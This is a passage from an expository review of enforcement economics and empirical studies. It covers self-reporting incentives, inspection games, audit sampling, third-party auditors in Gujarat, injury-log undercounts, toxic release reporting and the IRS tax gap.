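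The regulator saves money because it doesn't need to examine firms that have confessed. If 200 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule and all 200 admit it, the regulator examines 10 per cent of the other 800, so it does 80 examinations instead of 100.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider violations of different severity. In the best scheme, the regulator examines firms most often when they report no violation, less often when they admit a minor one, and not at all when they admit the worst. This resembles Border and Sobel's result, since a firm has no reason to confess falsely to the worst violation. The scheme suggests that an examiner of union returns should look harder at unions that answer "no" to the question about missing funds than at those that report a loss.

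Examiners weaken deterrence both when they miss violations and when they wrongly accuse innocent firms. Suppose they miss 20 per cent of violations and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the innocent firms they examine. With a $1 million fine and a 10 per cent chance of examination, a guilty firm expects to pay $80,000 and an innocent one $5,000. Obeying the rule therefore saves a firm $75,000 in expected fines, compared with $100,000 if examiners made no mistakes, so a violation worth $90,000 becomes profitable.

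The savings can also disappear if handling confessions is expensive. Suppose an examination costs $20,000 and collecting a payment costs $1,000. At an examination rate of 10 per cent, each confession saves $2,000 in examinations on average and adds $900 in collection costs. At 1 per cent, it saves $200 and adds $990. A regulator that rarely examines anyone may lose money by inviting confessions, although it might still want them for other reasons, for example so that a chemical spill is cleaned up early.

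In the model every guilty firm confesses, which doesn't happen in practice. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some firms don't know they have broken a rule, and that others know their violation would be unusually hard to find. They also thought the reduction for confessing was often too small. For example, a firm with a 10 per cent chance of paying $1 million has no financial reason to confess for a 50 per cent discount.

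### When the firm chooses its moment

A firm that reports every quarter can choose whether and when to cheat. Inspection games model this choice. Game theorists began studying these games in the 1960s for arms control and disarmament, and later applied them to accounting and pollution (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, generalises an early game by Melvin Dresher. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the firm can count the visits. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in four quarters, the firm plans to cheat at most once, and a violation costs the firm as much if the inspector catches it as it would gain if he didn't. Von Stengel's formula gives the following chances of inspection:

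| Quarter | Chance of inspection, if the inspector has not yet come |
|---|---|
| First | 1 in 5 |
| Second | 1 in 4 |
| Third | 1 in 3 |
| Fourth | Certain |

With these chances, the firm can't raise its average gain by choosing when to cheat. If it cheats in the first quarter, it has four chances in five of winning and one in five of losing the same amount, for an average of three-fifths of the gain. If it waits until the fourth quarter and cheats only if the inspection is already over, it has three chances in five of winning and otherwise loses nothing, so the average is the same. A predictable inspector would do worse, because the firm could cheat in a different quarter.

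Here too, the inspector does better if he can publicly commit to his random schedule. Von Stengel builds on Michael Maschler's 1966 result that, with this commitment, the firm obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. Once the inspector has used the last one, the firm can cheat freely for the rest of the year.

That last problem depends on the assumption that an inspector can detect a violation only in the period when he inspects. Retained records remove this restriction. If a firm must keep its records for five years, an examiner who comes in December can read the entries for March, and when he returns the next year he can read the entries for the quarter after his first visit. A firm that waits for him to leave before breaking the rules can still be caught if he returns before the retention period ends. This is probably the strongest argument for making the retention period much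 longer than the usual gap between examinations.

But old records are less useful when a violation causes harm quickly. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, notes that an inspector wants to detect violations as soon as possible as well as deter them. An examiner who finds a false entry four years later can punish the firm but may be too late to limit the damage.

### How many entries to read

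These models mostly assume that a check reveals everything. In practice an examiner may face thousands of entries and read only some. Suppose a firm's records contain 1,000 entries, 20 of which are false, and the examiner reads 100 at random. The chance that a given false entry escapes the sample is 900 in 1,000. If it does, the chance that the next one also escapes is 899 in 999, and so on for all 20:

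Chance of missing every false entry = (900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (881 ÷ 981) ≈ 0.12

The examiner therefore has about an 88 per cent chance of reading at least one false entry. If only one entry is false, the chance is 10 per cent.

| False entries among 1,000 | Chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 138 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
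| 1 | 10% | 950 |

Random samples are good at finding repeated misstatements, such as a clerk regularly misreporting hours, but they often miss a single large lie, which badly weakens deterrence. If a regulator examines 1.6 per cent of firms and each examination has a 10 per cent chance of finding the lie, a firm that lies has a 0.16 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty would then have to be $6.25 billion to deter a lie that gains the firm $10 million.

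An examiner is much more likely to catch a large false entry by reading the largest entries first. Suppose ten of the 1,000 entries are payments of $1 million and the other 990 are for $10,000. The examiner could read all ten large payments and 90 of the small ones, chosen at random. A false large payment is then certain to be in the sample, while the chance of reading any particular small one falls only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent. The penalty needed to deter a $10 million lie about a large payment falls to $625 million, which is still enormous. To lower it further, the regulator has to examine more firms or choose them better.

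Firms can respond by splitting a large payment into many small ones, so the examiner should also choose entries by risk. Entries just below a reporting threshold, unusual categories and transactions with related companies are obvious candidates. Part of the sample should stay random, because a firm that knows exactly which entries the examiner will read can put false information in the others.

The calculation also assumes that the examiner recognises every false entry he reads. If he recognises only half, the 88 per cent chance falls to about 64 per cent. No sample of the firm's entries, however large, can include transactions that the firm never recorded, so the examiner still needs an outside source to find them.

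### Why missing records need a heavy penalty

A firm that expects an examination can also destroy its records. Suppose the records would prove a violation that carries a $10 million penalty, while the penalty for missing records is $1 million. If the firm thinks the examiner will find the violation, it saves $9 million by destroying the records. To remove this incentive, the penalty for missing records must be at least as large as the penalty for the violation they would have shown.

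But the examiner doesn't know what the destroyed records contained. If the law sets the penalty for destroying records to match an average violation, firms with serious violations will destroy theirs, while firms with minor ones will keep them. The penalty therefore has to match the worst violation the records could have shown. Someone choosing between two offences compares the expected penalties for both, a general principle that Kaplow and Shavell discuss as marginal deterrence. Similarly, the collector in Border and Sobel's model always checks people who offer a payment that isn't on the schedule, and takes everything they have.

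A lower penalty could be enough if the examiner were likely to overlook the violation. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, keeping the records would cost the firm $1 million on average, and a slightly larger penalty for missing records would persuade it to keep them. But the firm can wait to decide whether to keep them. If the examiner receives a tip and asks for the file that shows the violation, discovery becomes almost certain and the firm again has $9 million to save, so the penalty must also be large enough to persuade it to keep the file then.

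The union law follows this rule for false returns by setting the same maximum penalty for destroying records as for filing a false return. But the missing vouchers might also have proved embezzlement, which carries a longer maximum sentence under the same Act, so a treasurer who had stolen money could still gain by burning them.

A heavy penalty also hurts firms that lose records by accident, such as in a fire or a computer failure. The union law makes destroying records a crime only if it is wilful, but this gives a dishonest firm a reason to stage an accident. A regulator could require firms to keep a second copy somewhere else, so that a single accident would not be a plausible excuse. It could also let a firm avoid the penalty by rebuilding the lost records from sources it doesn't control, such as its bank or suppliers.

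## Field experiments on audits and inspections

In the economic models, firms know roughly how likely an examination is and adjust their reports to it. This is hard to test with ordinary enforcement records, because officials mostly examine firms they already suspect. Examined firms therefore tend to have more violations than others, and a simple comparison could make it look as if examinations cause violations. In a randomised trial, officials examine firms or taxpayers chosen at random, so any large difference afterwards between the examined and unexamined groups is probably an effect of the examination.

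### Warning people of an examination

In 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue ran a trial with about 47,000 taxpayers to test several ways to make people report their income more honestly (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). The trial included audits with prior notice, better taxpayer services, two letters about compliance, and a redesigned tax form.

*Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, describes an experiment in which 1,724 randomly selected people received a letter before they filed their tax returns, warning that the returns would be "closely examined". The researchers compared the change in these people's tax since the previous year with the change in a control group that got no letter. People with low and middle incomes paid more after the warning, which suggests that some of them had been underpaying.

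The response came mainly from people with more opportunity to evade. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* reports that the letter had no statistically significant effect on people who had no self-employment or farm income and did not pay estimated tax (the instalments Americans owe on income from which nobody withholds tax). Most of these people presumably lived on wages their employers had already reported, so they had little to correct.

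The reported income of high-income taxpayers instead fell sharply relative to the control group. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggest that this could happen if an audit is a negotiation. The return is then an opening offer, and a taxpayer who expects to bargain has a reason to start low. But Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, point out that the fall was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. The possibility still matters for large firms, which resemble the high-income group more than the other taxpayers in the experiment. They have professional advisers and complicated accounts, and many expect an examination every year.

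Kleven and colleagues ran a much larger trial with the Danish tax agency, on a random sample of about 42,800 taxpayers. In 2007 the agency audited half of them thoroughly and without warning, and did not audit the other half, whatever their returns contained. In 2008 it sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that it would audit half of the people in their group. The remaining employees got no letter.

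The letters arrived shortly after the agency sent people tax returns already filled in with figures from employers, banks and pension funds, so the researchers could see which figures people changed after reading the warning. People who got a letter were more likely to raise the income they reported, and letters warning of a certain audit had a stronger effect than letters warning of a 50 per cent chance. The 2007 audits also led people to report more income a year later, apparently because they now thought they were more likely to be caught.

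This last result depended on the Danish taxpayers not knowing that their audits were part of a study, so that they could reasonably think the agency was watching them. When the American tax authority ran random audits for research, it told people that it had chosen them at random, so they learned little about their risk of being audited in future years.

People can also learn from an audit that cheating works. The laboratory experiment in Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* varied the share of undeclared income that an audit detected. Compliance rose after effective audits and fell after ineffective ones. This is weak evidence about real taxpayers, since the players in such experiments are mostly students and the sums are small. But the mechanism is plausible, because a firm that hides something and passes an examination learns that its hiding place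 works. A regulator that doubles its examinations without training its examiners may therefore do harm.

### Figures that an outsider has also reported

Kleven and colleagues also used the 2007 audits to measure tax evasion on two kinds of income. Third parties such as employers and banks had reported about 95 per cent of all income directly to the agency. Auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3 per cent of this third-party-reported income. For income that only the taxpayer reported, the share was about 37 per cent in the 2010 paper and 41.6 per cent in the version published in 2011.

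If a Dane earns a salary of 400,000 kroner and declares 350,000, the tax agency will almost certainly find out without an audit, because it compares her return with the figure her employer reported. This explains how compliance can be high in a country where audits are rare and penalties modest. Other researchers had attributed high compliance to patriotism, guilt or social norms. The Danish data show some link between evasion and factors such as age, sex, church membership and place of residence, but having income that nobody else reports has a much larger effect. In Minnesota, letters that appealed to social norms and fairness had no effect on compliance.

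The Danish experiment assigned audits at random, but not whether a third party reported a person's income. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways, including their willingness to cheat. The researchers could separate self-reported from third-party-reported income for each person, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It also helps that the earlier audits affected almost only self-reported income, where people had room to change their figures.

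The audits could detect only evasion that leaves a trace. A builder who takes cash and writes nothing down may pass a thorough audit, so the true gap between the two kinds of income is probably wider than the measured one.

The Danish agency gets the outside figures every year and checks every return against them. An American union examiner usually sees the bank's records only during an examination, so a treasurer's false return may never be checked against them. Outside records deter false reporting most when the regulator has them before the report arrives and compares every report with them.

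### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Factory pollution has no equivalent of the employer's wage report, so someone has to measure it at the plant. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to do this. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, takes readings, and sends a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. An auditor that files false reports can lose its certification.

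Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a more lenient one next time. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors therefore can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to need an audit. For a random half, they changed four things:

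- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

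The researchers also used the repeat readings, which they called back-checks, to test the accuracy of audits under the old system. Near the end of the second year, they sent the same engineers to a sample of the plants that had kept that system. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were above it. Auditors had put 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of back-checks. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, so many auditors seem to have written down a number within the limit without measuring anything.

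The table covers all the pollutants together and follows from the study's regression estimates.

| | Back-checks within the limit | Auditors' readings within the limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports differed depending on who had hired them. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

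Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit was 30 and the average reading was 191. The 0.21 estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, since its confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41. It also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the control group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

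The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were those far above it. More accurate reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was ready to act on them. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 50 per cent above the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

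The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so it is unclear which mattered most. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. When the bonus began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

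The reform also failed to get every plant to file an audit. In the first year, 30 per cent of plants under the new system and 26 per cent under the old one filed none, although the law allows the regulator to close a plant for this. Some claimed they were exempt. The researchers suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that did not file, which makes sense if plants are in practice punished more heavily for a bad report than for filing none.

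### How often to inspect, and whom

At about the same time, the Gujarat regulator also tried sending out its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that works with the state. Compliance rose only slightly.

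The inspectors carried out the extra visits. In a 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect a plant in the treatment group and to cite it for a violation. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, which emitted at least five times the limit. The programme would therefore have looked successful if judged by its inspections and citations.

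The regulator had already been visiting the plants it most suspected. Duflo and colleagues found that half of the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random extra visits therefore went mostly to plants that polluted less. According to the 2014 paper, the average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much in penalties and clean-up as it cost a plant in the control group.

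The researchers then used a model of the regulator and the plants to simulate other policies. Inspections that the regulator chose itself reduced simulated pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on the model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the finding that compliance hardly changed. The regulator also had poor information about which plants were dirty, and better measurements could have improved its choices. The auditors' reports should have supplied those measurements, but the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use.

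Random inspections worked better in California. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and injury costs by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business. Serious injuries are rare at any one workplace, so with this sample size the true effects could be much smaller or larger than these estimates.

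The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the employers' own logs. This was sensible because an inspection may persuade an employer to record injuries it used to leave out. The log would then show more injuries even if the workplace had become safer. A regulator that judges its examinations by firms' own summary reports can similarly mistake more honest reporting for a rise in violations.

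California's agency chose workplaces at random from industries with high injury rates, so even a randomly chosen workplace was likely to have hazards that the employer could fix. This may explain much of the difference from Gujarat, where the extra visits went to plants that inspectors had already judged less urgent. Both results are consistent with choosing a high-risk group first and then inspecting at random within it.

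### Applying the results to a few large firms

All these trials compared hundreds or thousands of people or firms, and violations were common. More than 40 per cent of the back-check readings in Gujarat's control group were above the limit. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a trial of a rule for five very large firms, where the worst violation might happen once in decades.

Trials need far more firms when violations are rare. If 30 per cent of firms break a rule each year and a new form of examination would halve that, a trial needs about 120 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. If only 1 per cent break the rule, it needs about 4,700 in each group. With five firms, collecting those roughly 9,400 yearly observations would take nearly 1,900 years.

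Keeping a control group unaffected would also be difficult. In Gujarat, the engineers' visits to plants under the old system were not supposed to influence the auditors. Yet auditors who had recently had a back-check at one of these plants seem to have reported more accurately at others, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. If word can spread like this among several hundred plants, five competing firms will all hear about an examination of any one of them, and none will be unaffected enough to serve as a comparison.

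Back-checks work well for pollution because a boiler that was dirty on the day of the audit will probably still be dirty ten days later. An engineer can't go back and measure a one-time event, so he has to rely on records made at the time, most of which will belong to the firm. A random 20 per cent back-check will also miss a single concealed violation four times in five.

The sums were also small. The most accurate auditors in Gujarat earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate. A very large firm could offer an auditor far more in future business, openly or otherwise. Duflo and colleagues expect some details to change in other markets. For example, they suggest assigning an auditor for more than one year where learning a client's books takes a long time. They also warn that their results cover only two years, and that the engineers who did the back-checks might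 have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had continued.

The Danish result probably carries over best. It depends on whether the regulator has a second figure from someone with no reason to lie, and a regulator can have that for a large firm as well as a small one. But a large firm may have more influence over its suppliers and customers than an employee has over a payroll department, so the regulator would have to ask how independent the second figure is.

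A regulator of five firms could still run useful experiments inside them. A large firm may have dozens of sites and many thousands of records, and the regulator could randomly choose which to back-check and how much notice to give. It could then measure how accurate the firm's routine entries are and whether notice changes them, but it would learn much less about anything the firm never recorded.

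## Studies that checked summaries against records or measurements

Researchers have tried to measure what firms leave out by comparing their reports with other evidence, such as hospital files, air monitors and random tax audits. In some cases, the firm's summary misrepresented accurate records. In others, the summary matched the records, but the records were wrong. An examiner who reads the records has a good chance of finding a false summary, but finding false records usually requires evidence that the firm did not create.

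### Six ways a summary can conceal

A summary report can hide a great deal without containing a wrong number.

| Method | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding unlike things together | A factory reports 100 tonnes of chemical releases, of which 99 are a mild solvent and one is mercury | The factory's records for each chemical |
| Netting | A bank that has borrowed $50 billion and lent $48 billion reports the $2 billion difference | The bank's ledgers |
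| Choice of reporting date | A firm repays loans on the last day of the quarter and borrows again the next morning | Daily balances |
| Classification below a reporting threshold | An employer treats a wound that needed stitches as first aid | The medical record, if it mentions the stitches |
| Estimates in place of measurements | A plant multiplies its output by a standard rate instead of measuring what leaves the chimney | The plant's records show the method, but only a measurement shows the true amount |
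| Omission of a whole unit or site | A company with 12 warehouses reports on 11 | An independent list of the company's sites |

Suppose two firms each report net debt of $20 million on 31 March.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed, 31 March | $20 million | $120 million |
| Lent to others, 31 March | None | $100 million |
| Reported net debt, 31 March | $20 million | $20 million |
| Borrowed, every other day of the quarter | $20 million | $320 million |
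| Net debt, every other day of the quarter | $20 million | $220 million |

On 31 March firm B sold $200 million of bonds and used the money to repay loans. The next day it borrowed the money again and bought the bonds back. If firm B's own borrowers fail to repay half of what they owe, it loses $50 million, while firm A loses nothing. Nobody could distinguish the two firms by their reports, but an examiner with firm B's ledgers would see the difference within minutes. If firm B had also left a loan out of its ledgers, the examiner would need the lender's records to find it.

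### Bank balance sheets at the end of the quarter

A bank's quarterly call report gives its balance sheet on the last day of the quarter, so daily data can show whether that day was typical. In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) used confidential daily records of American repo borrowing, in which banks and dealers take short-term loans against securities. He found that non-American banks cut this borrowing by an average of $170 billion at the end of each quarter, about 10 per cent of the part of the market he studied.

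Lenders might also have wanted to lend less at the end of a quarter, whatever the banks were reporting. But the banks that cut their borrowing had a particular reason to, because their home regulators measured their debt on the quarter's last day. American banks had less to gain from cutting, since their main leverage measure used an average over the quarter.

Reporting averages largely solves this problem. Over a 90-day quarter, firm B's average net debt is $217.8 million, so one day of low debt barely changes it. Call reports already include a schedule of quarterly averages, which a supervisor can compare with the closing balances. Lehman Brothers used a more elaborate method to reduce its reported debt at quarter-ends. In all these cases the transactions were in the firms' books, so an examiner could have found them without outside evidence.

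### Injury logs compared with other records

Injuries are harder to check, because the employer's log may itself be incomplete. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) reports that OSHA tested the logs each year at about 250 of the 130,000 larger workplaces in industries it classed as high-hazard. Inspectors took a random sample of workers at each site and looked for injuries in their compensation, medical and absence records. A contractor that analysed the results for 2003 to 2005 found that the logs were over 90 per cent accurate.

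But the employer supplied all of those records. Workers were the only other source. Inspectors interviewed them in about half of the audits, and usually spoke to fewer than the procedure recommended. A worker injured in January 2007 might not have met an inspector until autumn 2009, and by then many workers had left or forgotten the details. The 90 per cent figure therefore mostly shows that the log agreed with the employer's other records.

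In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed By the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) went beyond the OSHA log by matching people in a federal survey to Michigan's workers' compensation records for 1999 to 2001. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Department of Labor's statistical agency, conducts the survey each year, asking a sample of employers for figures from their OSHA logs. The match covered workers who had missed more than seven days of work, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole state.

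| Average number of workers a year | In the BLS survey | Not in the BLS survey |
|---|---|---|
| In compensation records | 13,685 | 48,579 |
| Not in compensation records | 17,115 | 15,654 (estimated) |

The two sources together contained 79,379 workers, and the survey missed 61 per cent of them. The researchers estimated that another 15,654 workers were in neither source, and including them raises the share the survey missed to 68 per cent.

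Rosenman and colleagues used a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many workers were in neither source. The compensation records contained 44 per cent of the workers in the BLS survey. If they also contained 44 per cent of the workers the survey missed, about 61,000 workers would be in neither source. The researchers instead did the calculation separately for different types of injury and workplace, which gave 15,654. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the grouping. It also assumes that a worker's presence in one source doesn't affect the chance of being in the other. An employer who files a compensation claim is probably more likely to log the injury too, which would make the estimate too low. The 61 per cent figure doesn't depend on the grouping or on this assumption.

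The result depends on matching people correctly. Most of the BLS records had no social security number, so the researchers had to compare names, ages, employers and dates, and decide whether "Robert" and "Bob" were the same man. They counted doubtful pairs as matches, which made the gap smaller.

They also compared total injuries company by company, using three more databases, and found that the survey captured 74 per cent of the combined total. This comparison probably understates the gap, because it assumes that injuries at the same company in different databases happened to the same people. If the log lists five injured workers and the compensation files list five others, the method counts five injuries instead of ten.

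### Why the injury gap is hard to measure

Part of the gap may come from differences in definition. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009), two BLS economists, warned that researchers must exclude cases that only one of the two systems covers, or they will mistake a difference in scope for underreporting. For example, some of the Michigan compensation records were disputed claims, and not all of these will have been for injuries that OSHA requires employers to log. Ruser (2008), in *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses*, notes that some researchers put the undercount at 20 to 70 per cent, while others disputed how much of it was real.

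Misclassification can also make a recorded injury look missing. Gunter (2016), in *An update on SOII undercount research activities*, describes interviews in four states in which researchers gave employers an invented case. A worker cuts his arm on a Friday, and the doctor recommends two days off. He has no weekend shift and returns on Monday. OSHA counts calendar days, so the case has two days away from work. Most employers knew they had to record the injury, but many did not record any days away. Since the BLS collects names only for workers with days away, a researcher searching its data for such a worker would not find him.

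This may explain an odd pattern in older studies that Rosenman and colleagues cite. A check of employers' records at 200 workplaces in 1987 found that 10 per cent of all cases were missing, but 25 per cent of cases with lost workdays were. A national check in 1998 found a similar pattern. Employers seem unlikely to forget serious injuries more easily than minor ones, so they may well have recorded some serious injuries in the wrong column.

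Researchers in Washington State made a more careful comparison for 2002 to 2011, removing compensation claims that fell outside the survey's scope. Employers had reported only about 70 per cent of the eligible claims, according to Gunter. Workplaces with more than 1,000 employees reported the highest share. Employers reported a higher share of fractures and bruises than of sprains and strains, which are less visible.

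The Washington researchers then asked 103 employers about 171 claims that seemed to be missing from the 2012 survey.

| Explanation | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The OSHA log was inaccurate | 78 | 45% |
| The employer filled in the survey wrongly | 25 | 15% |
| The definitions differed, or the claim was hard to match | 60 | 35% |

This is the best evidence here on how to tell false summaries from false records. Of the 103 claims that were missing because of an employer's mistake, 78 were missing because the log was wrong. An examiner who only checked the survey answers against the log would have found at most 25 of them. The researchers chose the employers to learn about possible reasons for missing claims rather than to represent the state, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere. The BLS says in its *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Data Quality Research*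 that its studies confirm that the survey misses cases but could not determine the leading cause.

The same examiner could have found many of the 78 errors by asking for the employer's compensation file. Rosenman and colleagues had heard that in some larger companies one person keeps the log and another handles compensation. Records that different staff keep for different purposes are less likely to contain the same omission, so an examiner should ask for both.

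### Injuries that the employer's files may not show

Some injuries are missing from both the log and the medical record, or are recorded in both as less serious than they were. For its 2009 report, the GAO also surveyed a random sample of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who specialise in treating workers. More than a third said that company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate but would keep an injury out of the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker to several providers until he found one who would certify that first aid was enough. The log would then match the medical record, so an examiner would have to speak to the worker or the providers who had refused to certify this to find the omission. Two-thirds of the practitioners had also seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury.

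Hospital records are more independent of the employer. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* (Reilly, Wang and Rosenman, 2022) used them to check compliance with Michigan's rule that employers must report most work-related hospital admissions within 24 hours. The rule requires reports of individual events, not summaries, but the study shows how a second source can reveal missing reports. It matched names, companies, dates and injuries for 2016 to 2018 and identified 2,887 workers who should have been reported. Employers had reported 1,260 of them, or 43.6 per cent.

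That figure may be too high, because it includes 649 workers whom only employers had reported and leaves out anyone missing from both sources. Employers had reported 611 of the 2,238 workers on the hospitals' list, or 27 per cent. The hospital data were also incomplete, since they lacked the other 649 workers, partly because hospitals identified most cases by whether workers' compensation was expected to pay. A regulator with two incomplete lists can still find many cases that one list alone would miss.

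Employers can also leave out an entire workplace. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) used Census data on the size and industry of American workplaces to estimate how many had to send OSHA their annual injury totals.

| Year | Workplaces that reported | Workplaces that had to report (estimated) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 159,000 | 451,000 | 35% |
| 2017 | 189,000 | 454,000 | 42% |
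| 2018 | 212,000 | 459,000 | 46% |

The Census categories do not match OSHA's rules exactly, and the GAO had to exclude about 90,000 reports over the three years for technical reasons, such as a missing industry code. Counting them all would have raised the overall share only from 41 to 48 per cent. OSHA identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have reported in 2019 and sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. Some of the missing workplaces may have kept perfect logs. But OSHA uses the totals to choose workplaces for inspection, so a dangerous workplace could lower its chance of inspection by not reporting.

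### Toxic releases compared with air monitors

Many American factories must report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that factories reported with the concentrations that EPA monitors measured. The factories reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

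This comparison can't show how many tonnes plants left out of their reports. A plant reports the weight of a chemical it released over a year, while a monitor measures the chemical's concentration in the air at one place. Wind, traffic and smaller sources that don't have to report can keep that concentration high even after a plant has cut its emissions. A mismatch gives an inspector a reason to visit the plants near a monitor, but it doesn't prove any of them lied.

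De Marchi and Hamilton also tested whether the first digits of the reported figures followed Benford's law. In many sets of natural measurements, about 30 per cent of the figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with a 9, as the law predicts. People who invent numbers tend to use the first digits more evenly. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit Benford's law. Invented figures could explain this, but so could rounding or a shared formula.

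Many plants use formulas to calculate their releases instead of measuring them. One method the National Academies describes is to subtract the amount of a chemical in the finished product from the amount the plant bought. If a plant buys 1,000 tonnes and its products contain 990 tonnes, it reports a release of 10 tonnes. But if the purchase figure is wrong by up to 1 per cent, the true release could be anything from zero to 20 tonnes. An examiner who checked the invoices and the subtraction might find nothing wrong, and would have to measure the release to know how far off the report was.

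The errors don't always make plants look better, so a regulator that treats every discrepancy as concealment will waste some inspections. An association of public sewage agencies, now called NACWA, compared the inventory with sewage plants' own monitoring and found that factories had reported releasing acids that they had used to neutralise waste water. Under the EPA's rules, they should have reported zero. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, sent a reporter to look into an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in the inventory's data for Portland, but the hot spot turned out not to exist.

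The EPA has sometimes visited plants to check their calculations and their use of the reporting thresholds. These visits were voluntary and confidential, according to its *TRI Data Quality Reports* page. Such visits are a good way to find honest mistakes, but a plant with something to hide could decline.

### Tax returns compared with random audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much income Americans fail to declare. Auditors don't find everything, so the IRS adds an estimate of the income they missed. It then calculates the net amount people misreported as a share of the amount they should have reported.

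The latest tax gap figures are the IRS's projections for tax year 2022, published in October 2024. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* says newer estimates are late.

| What the IRS receives from third parties | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld (wages and salaries) | 1% |
| Full reports, without withholding | 6% |
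| Some reports | 15% |
| Few or no reports | 55% |

The last group accounts for $179 billion of the $381 billion in individual income tax that the IRS projects was lost to underreporting, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget research group. Sole proprietors outside farming account for $117 billion.

The pattern closely resembles the one in the Danish experiment, but third-party reports may not explain all of it. Employers withhold tax from wages, so an employee who hid part of her salary would often gain nothing until she claimed a refund. Business owners have to work out their expenses under complicated rules, and some of what the IRS counts as misreporting is honest error. The 55 per cent rate is also less certain than the 1 per cent rate, because it depends more on the IRS's estimate of what auditors missed.

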